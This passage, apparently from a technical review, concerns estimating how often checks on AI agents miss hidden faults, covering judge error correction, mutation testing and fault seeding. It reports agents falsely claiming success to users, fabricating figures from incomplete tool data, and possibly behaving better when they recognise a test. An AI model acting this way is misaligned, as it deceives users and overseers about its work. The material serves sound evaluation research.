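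Researchers have checked some of these detectors, but usually only in part. Cao and colleagues did the most thorough review, reading all 131 airline successes that the GPT-5 judge had flagged and confirming faults in 124. Some false alarms were about wording, as when the judge flagged "forfeited" used in place of "non-refundable". They report no similar review of the successes that the judge passed, so the number of faults it missed is unknown. The judge also had each task's correct solution, which may have made it more lenient, as reference answers did for some judges of physics solutions.

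Sharma and colleagues had people check 13 flagged evaluations and found no false alarms. With so few cases, as many as 25% of the flags could still be wrong. The check also covered only telecom runs and one of AgentPex's seven evaluators. In Vo and colleagues' study, two coauthors reviewed 60 of the model judge's verdicts and agreed with 57, but their review didn't test whether the written rules describe real faults.

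Fixed rules give the same verdict every time, but that verdict can still depend on a model's reading of the run. In BABA-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna translates the agent's ordinary sentences into operations that the software can check. A bad translation could create a violation or hide one. The software also doesn't check 134 rules of conduct that require judgment, so the 28% excludes any run that broke only those.

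For AgentLens, five people and two models labelled individual actions as exploration, editing, testing or bookkeeping, and they agreed on 96% of them. Their agreement supports the labels used in the score, but nobody tested whether a reviewer would call the resulting Lucky Passes faulty. Sahoo and colleagues describe two Lucky Passes on the same problem in which the agent never edited the program's source code. An unchanged program shouldn't pass tests that it previously failed, so either the software overlooked an edit or the runs didn't really pass.

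The AgentLens cutoff is hard to justify too. AgentLens chose it to separate passing from failing runs on a different score, then applied it to one that gives every passing run 10 extra points. Without those points, the same cutoff would label as lucky every passing run that now scores below 57. Three of the eight models average below that, so their typical successful run would count as lucky.

ClawTrack's grader agreed closely with people (a correlation of 0.912), and four different judge models gave similar scores. But the result depends on the cutoff of 0.60. On the tasks without images or video, 15 of the 20 models had average process scores between 0.56 and 0.64, so a small change in the cutoff could reclassify many runs. Wu and colleagues also describe the cutoff as filtering "21.2% of lucky passes", which could mean a share of the passing runs or of all runs.

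In an extreme case, the measured share of successful runs with hidden faults can depend entirely on the detector. For the ten successful coding runs in the study by Shen and colleagues, this share would be 80% according to the GPT-6 judges, 10% according to one human annotator and 0% according to another.

### Correcting a headline rate

If we know how often a detector errs, we can correct for it. Let π be the true share of faulty runs among the successes. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of faulty runs that the detector flags, and specificity, Sp, is the share of sound runs that it leaves alone. The flagged share is then

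observed = Se·π + (1 − Sp)·(1 − π)

Solving for π gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (observed + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In Cao and colleagues' audit, GPT-5 succeeded in about 120 airline runs and the judge flagged 32 of them, or 27%. The true share could be much lower or higher:

| Specificity | True share if sensitivity is 60% | True share if sensitivity is 90% |
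|---|---|---|
| 98% | 43% | 28% |
| 90% | 33% | 21% |
| 80% | 17% | 10% |

The manual review confirmed 30 of the 32 flags, so the judge wrongly flagged only two sound runs, and its specificity must be close to 98%. Only the top row matches that figure. If the reviewers were right, at least 25% of the successes were faulty (30 of 120), and the share could exceed 40% if the judge missed many faults. To find out how many it missed, someone would have to read a sample of the 88 successes it passed.

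False alarms matter most when the reported rate is low. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 10.7% of runs, the AgentLens figure, even if only about 1% were faulty.

A judge that often flags sound runs can also produce a misleadingly high rate. Shen and colleagues' GPT-6 judges flagged 46 of 47 failed runs and 8 of 10 successful ones. If we treat all the failed runs as faulty and all the successful ones as sound, a judge with those error rates would produce AgentPex's 83% even if the true share were only about 15%. This is not an estimate of AgentPex's error, because AgentPex uses a different model and more specific rules, but its small human check can't establish how often it wrongly flags sound runs.

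The correction covers only mistakes in applying a definition, so it can't settle whether a friendly remark about an itinerary should count as a fault.

### When the agent wrongly says it succeeded

Advani studied a different problem, in which the agent fails but tells the user it succeeded. In one example, an airline agent announces a refund of $686, but the database contains no record of it. An end-state comparison would catch this, so these runs don't belong among the hidden faults in the table of audits. A company that relied on the agent's closing message would miss these failures.

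Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, and 1,730 of them failed. The agent claimed success in 616 of the failures (36%). The share was 45% in the airline tasks and about 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated user can also check whether the problem is fixed. Advani identified the claims using fixed text patterns, which matched human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures.

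If we treat the closing message as an outcome check, it misses 36% of failed tasks. Its hidden-fault share is much lower. If every agent that succeeded also said so, there would be 8,762 claimed successes (8,146 real and 616 false), and 7% of them would be false.

On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, Advani found false claims in 75.8% of the failed runs in which the agent recorded a verdict on its own work. This figure excludes two agent designs that report success whenever they finish, and it comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

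A simple classifier based on word frequencies was better than the model judges at spotting false claims. On τ²-bench, when each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the best judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Comparing the agent's claim directly with the database would avoid both problems wherever the developer has access to the records.

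## From planted faults to a miss rate in real use

A miss rate measured on planted faults applies to real use only if the check misses real faults about as often as planted ones. Software testers have studied this question for decades, but there is still little evidence for agents.

### Mutants and real bugs in software

Mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, the claim that tests which catch simple errors also catch most complex ones. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, using 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. Tests that run more of the code tend to kill more mutants and find more real faults, so the researchers controlled for how much code each suite ran and still found a significant correlation between the two kinds of detection. For 73% of the faults, adding a test that exposed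 the fault also increased the number of mutants killed. The usual mutation operators imitated the remaining faults poorly or not at all. These included calls with two arguments swapped and faults that could be fixed only by changing the algorithm.

Most mutants have no close counterpart among real faults. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults by how many tests failed and why. Only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and about half of the faults had at least one such mutant.

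In 2018, Papadakis and colleagues examined whether the number of tests explained the earlier correlations between mutation scores and real fault detection. A larger suite kills more mutants and finds more bugs because it contains more tests. According to *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), they found that the correlation was weak once they held suite size constant. Checks on agents could have the same problem. A checklist of 97 rules will flag more planted faults and more real ones than a checklist of five, even if its rules are no better.

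Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the comparison with about 100,000 tests written by 11 language models. Across models, the average mutation score correlated with the rate of detecting real bugs at 0.86, and at 0.83 when every suite had ten tests. Among suites written by the same model, the correlation was weak. The strong correlation rests on only 13 data points, one per model, or one per mode for models that ran in two modes. These results suggest that mutation scores can help to choose between very different test writers but are little help in choosing among one writer's suites.

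A correlation between mutation scores and real-fault detection is also not enough to estimate a miss rate. If check A kills more mutants than check B and also finds more real faults, mutants rank the two checks correctly, even if A kills 90% of mutants and catches only 40% of real faults. Estimating a miss rate from a mutation score requires the two detection rates to be about equal. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews et al., 2005) offers some evidence for this in software, where mutants made by operators resembled real faults. Faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, so a miss rate based on them would have been too high.

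### A theorem that depends on the coupling effect

Bhardwaj gives a formula that appears to settle the matter for agents. Let τ be the mutation score of a test suite, δ the size of a real regression's effect on the agent's behaviour, and δ₀ the average effect of one mutation. Then

P(the suite detects the regression) ≥ τ · (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀))

With a mutation score of 0.8, the suite would detect a regression as large as an average mutation at least 51% of the time, and one three times as large at least 76% of the time.

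The proof assumes that any real regression is equivalent to a series of L mutations, and that the suite misses the regression only if it would miss every mutation in the series. It also assumes that the chance of missing each mutation is at most 1 − τ and that the misses are independent, so the chance of missing them all is at most (1 − τ)^L. Finally, it assumes that L is at least δ/δ₀, and the formula follows by algebra.

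Nearly all of this depends on the first two assumptions. The suite can miss every mutation in the series only if it misses the first, which happens with probability at most 1 − τ. It therefore detects the regression with probability at least τ, which is a stronger guarantee than the theorem's. This argument doesn't need independence or the exponential. In effect, the theorem assumes that real regressions are at least as easy to detect as mutants, which is what an evaluator needs to find out.

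The assumptions can fail in agents. Two errors may cancel out, like the missed delivery charge and misread discount described earlier, so a suite might detect either one alone but miss the pair. Real regressions may also mostly be the kinds of mutation the suite misses, which would make the chance of missing each one higher than 1 − τ. And τ may be too high, because Bhardwaj presumes that a mutant is equivalent if repeated trials show no significant difference, and acknowledges that this can inflate the score.

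Bhardwaj also acknowledges that nobody has validated the coupling effect for agents at scale. In the published comparison of testing methods, every agent's pass rate stayed at 100%, so the methods had no drop in performance to detect. Experiments with deliberate regressions were still in preparation.

### Sixty runs by a real agent

The most direct evidence for agents comes from Mohammadi's support desk. The planted faults there are edits to scripted runs, so Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 refund requests itself, under the same written procedure. Mohammadi identified 13 faulty runs using fixed rules and a comparison with the correct outcome. All 13 were early stops, in which the agent finished without doing what the case required. They included all ten requests about orders the shop had already refunded, and three involving an order that belonged to someone else. The outcome was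 wrong in ten of the 13 runs and right in the other three.

The planted set contained equal numbers of six kinds of fault, a very different mix from the real faults. Detection rates also differed, even within one kind of fault. The step judge, which reads the whole record and checks each step, flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops but only 6 of the 13 real ones, so it missed 12% of the planted early stops and 54% of the real ones. If the 13 runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand, but they came from only two situations.

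The planted early stops always ended with a message that the agent was looking into the request. In the seven real early stops that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution. Mohammadi's injector never produces that kind of stop, so although its operator has the right name for the fault, it imitates only the most obvious form.

The reply-only judge, which had done much worse on planted faults overall, flagged 11 of the 13 real ones. It also flagged 18 of the 47 other runs, compared with 4 for the step judge, so part of its higher detection rate comes from flagging more runs in general.

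False-alarm rates from scripted runs may not carry over to real use either, because scripted runs lack much of the harmless variation found in real ones. The step judge flagged none of 141 clean scripted runs but 4 of the agent's other 47 runs (9%). Each of those 4 repeated a tool call, so some people would count them as real faults. A fixed rule that required the scripted order of calls flagged none of 100 clean scripted runs but 27 of the agent's 47, mostly because the agent had passed a case to a person more than once.

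These results come from one small model, which also served as the judge. The rules that identified the 13 faults could not detect invented promises or useless lookups, so the agent may have made those errors too. The experiment can't establish a general miss rate, but it shows that the miss rate for planted faults can differ greatly from the miss rate in real use.

### Cascading faults and models that recognise a test

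Most mutants contain one fault, while a real run may contain several. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces where the faults in failed runs began. Where it places the decisive fault later than the original label did, the labelled step was usually a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different, uncorrected fault caused the failure.

A run with several faults can be easier or harder to catch than a run with one. If a check misses each of three unrelated faults half the time, it misses all three only 12.5% of the time. But faults in a cascade often share a cause. An agent that misreads the purchase date will then apply the wrong part of the policy, refund the wrong amount and give a consistent explanation, so a check that looks for contradictions may find none. The mathematics judges described earlier accepted a wrong answer more often when the same wrong value ran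 through the whole solution.

An evaluator can plant cascades by introducing one fault in a live run and letting the agent continue, but the agent partly determines how the fault develops. He and colleagues found that the agent may see the evidence against a planted error early, late or never. A single miss rate for one operator would therefore mix runs that pose quite different problems for a check.

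Test results can also differ from those in real use if a model recognises the test. An agent that detects signs of an evaluation may follow the procedure more carefully than it does with customers, so the test understates how often it commits faults. Signs of editing can also make a judge's miss rate look too low, as explained earlier. Planting faults in finished records removes the effect on the agent but not the effect on the judge. The evaluator can estimate the fault rate from records of ordinary work, where the agent is not being tested.

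### Estimating unknown faults from known ones

Fault seeding uses planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. Harlan Mills applied it to software at IBM in 1972. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by releasing marked fish and seeing what share of them turns up in a later catch.

Suppose an evaluator mixes S planted faulty runs into a batch of real ones, and a check flags s of the planted runs. It also flags some real runs, and people confirm that n of those are faulty. If the check is equally likely to detect planted and real faults, then s/S ≈ n/N, where N is the total number of faulty real runs. This gives

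N ≈ n · S / s

For example, if the check catches 80 of 100 planted faults and 24 real ones, the estimate is 24 × 100/80 = 30 real faults, of which 6 remain hidden. But if the check actually catches only 40% of real faults, there are 60 real faults and 36 remain hidden. The evaluator can't detect this error from the batch, because it contains the same 24 confirmed faults in both cases.

The formula's weak assumption is that real faults are as easy to detect as planted ones, and it failed in Mohammadi's 60 runs. The step judge caught 44 of 50 planted early stops and 6 real ones. From these counts, the formula estimates 6 × 50/44, or about 7, real early stops, which would mean the judge missed about one. There were at least 13, so it missed at least seven.

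If planted faults are harder to detect than real ones, as Andrews and colleagues suspected of faults planted by hand, the formula instead overestimates the number of hidden faults.

### From mutation score to miss rate

A mutation score needs two adjustments before it can serve as a miss rate in real use.

First, one minus the mutation score equals the miss rate only if the check passes every clean parent. A check kills a mutant only if it gives the mutant and its clean parent different verdicts. If it flags both, the mutant doesn't count as killed, even though the check flagged the faulty run. When a check flags any clean parents, the evaluator should calculate the miss rate directly, as the share of faulty runs that pass. Scores based on comparing pass rates over many repeated runs can't be converted to a miss rate, because they measure whether a suite detects a changed agent, not whether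 a check detects one faulty run.

The second adjustment is for the mix of faults. If mₒ is the miss rate for faults made by operator o, and wₒ is the share of real faults that are of that kind, then

m = Σ wₒ · mₒ

Suppose a judge reads the refund agent's full records, and an evaluator has planted equal numbers of four faults. The figures are invented to show the calculation:

| Fault | Miss rate | Share of planted faults | Share of real faults |
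|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount refunded | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| Stopped early | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Eligibility check skipped | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Unsupported claim in the reply | 80% | 25% | 50% |
| **All faults** | | **30%** | **50%** |

The judge missed 30% of the planted faults, but it would miss 50% of faults in the mix found in real use (0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5).

The kind of fault can also matter more than the model. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports 2,100 runs in which tools failed in different ways. When a tool returned plausible but incomplete data, agents confidently gave a specific wrong answer in 38% of runs. One agent added up half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When a tool refused access outright, agents reported the failure honestly in 78% of runs. An evaluator who plants mostly access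 refusals would therefore have few convincing wrong answers on which to test an outcome check.

The weight for each type of fault has to come from real runs. In the failed runs analyzed in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 42% of the main faults were wrong decisions despite adequate information, 26% were fabrications and 11% were observations that the agent misread or dropped. In one form of fabrication, the agent passed a placeholder, such as a dummy access key, to a tool that then reported success. Faults that leave the outcome intact are the ones an outcome check is most likely to miss, and their mix may differ from the mix in failed runs.

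Some real faults will match no operator. If they make up 20% of the total and the 50% miss rate holds for the rest, the overall miss rate is between 40% (if the check catches all the unmatched faults) and 60% (if it catches none).

### From miss rate to hidden-fault share

The formula for the hidden-fault share in the first section is an application of Bayes' rule. With m for the miss rate, f for the share of runs that are faulty and a for the false-alarm rate, it becomes

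hidden-fault share = m·f / (m·f + (1 − a)·(1 − f))

Suppose 20% of runs are faulty, the miss rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Out of 10,000 runs, 2,000 are faulty, and the check passes 1,000 of those. It also passes 7,600 of the 8,000 sound runs. So 1,000 of the 8,600 runs that pass, or 11.6%, are faulty. An evaluator who used the unweighted miss rate of 30% would have calculated 7.3%.

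The next table shows what happens to the 11.6% when one input changes and the other two stay the same.

| Input | Hidden-fault share if halved | Hidden-fault share if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate, 20% | 5.5% | 26.0% |
| Miss rate, 50% | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| False-alarm rate, 5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |

The reason is easier to see in odds, which are the number of faulty passes for each sound one:

hidden-fault odds = f/(1 − f) × m/(1 − a)

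Doubling the miss rate doubles the odds that a run that passes is faulty. Doubling the fault rate from 20% to 40% multiplies those odds by 2.7, because there are also fewer sound runs. Doubling the false-alarm rate raises them by only about 6%, because 1 − a falls from 0.95 to 0.90. False alarms therefore hardly affect how far a developer can trust a pass, but they still matter for staffing, since the check in this example wrongly flags 400 sound runs.

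The fault rate thus matters most, and planted faults provide no information about it. An evaluator might try to infer it from how often the check flags real runs. In the example, the check flags 14% of runs, and the correction for detector errors from the previous section gives

f = (0.14 − a) / (1 − m − a) = 0.09 / 0.45 = 20%

But this makes the result depend on the miss rate twice. Suppose the check really misses 70% of real faults, while planted faults suggested 50%. The same 14% flag rate then implies a fault rate of 0.09/0.25, or 36%. The hidden-fault share would be 29%, but the evaluator would report 11.6%. Fault seeding has the same weakness, since both methods use planted faults to estimate how many real ones the check missed.

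### Data for a credible estimate

The most useful addition is a random sample of passed runs that people read and label without using the check. Suppose they read 200 of the 8,600 passed runs and find faults in 23. The estimated hidden-fault share is then 11.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 17%, and it doesn't depend on any planted fault.

An evaluator who also labels a sample of flagged runs can estimate the miss rate. If 71 of 100 sampled flagged runs are faulty, then about 994 of the 1,400 flagged runs are faulty, along with about 989 of the 8,600 passed runs. The check missed about half of these 1,983 faulty runs. Allowing only for uncertainty in the passed sample, the miss rate is between about 40% and 59%. The evaluator can compare this estimate with the weighted miss rate from planted faults. Close agreement would support using the planted faults for similar checks, while a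 large gap would show that the operators or weights were wrong.

The same labels give the real fault mix once the evaluator weights each fault by the number of runs its sampled run represents. Each passed run in the sample represents 43 runs and each flagged run represents 14, so a fault found in a passed run should count about three times as much as one found in a flagged run. Unweighted counts would overstate the share of faults that the check already catches.

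Human raters also miss faults. Adding planted faults to their sample gives a rough estimate of how many they miss, though this again assumes that planted faults are as easy to detect as naturally occurring ones. At least two people should label each run independently, for the same reasons that apply to surviving mutants.

Clean controls should include real runs that people have judged sound, because scripted runs can make the false-alarm rate look too low. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a check repaired using certain mutants can look perfect on those mutants, so it also helps to hold out some operators until the check is final.

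The inputs and the result all need intervals. If the fault rate is between 15% and 25%, the miss rate between 40% and 60%, and the false-alarm rate between 2% and 8%, the hidden-fault share could be from 6.7% to 17.9%. It reaches those extremes only when all three inputs are at the ends of their ranges. Drawing many random values for each input and recalculating the share would give a narrower interval, but that interval would account only for sampling error, not for error from a poor choice of operators.

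Even when an audit can measure the hidden-fault share directly, planting faults is useful if hidden faults are rare. If 1% of passed runs are faulty, raters would have to read about 2,000 to find 20 faults, and if they found none in 200, the share could still be as high as 1.8%. An evaluator can plant 20 examples of a rare fault in minutes and learn whether a check recognises them. The audit can then focus on how often the fault occurs and whether the planted examples resemble the real ones.
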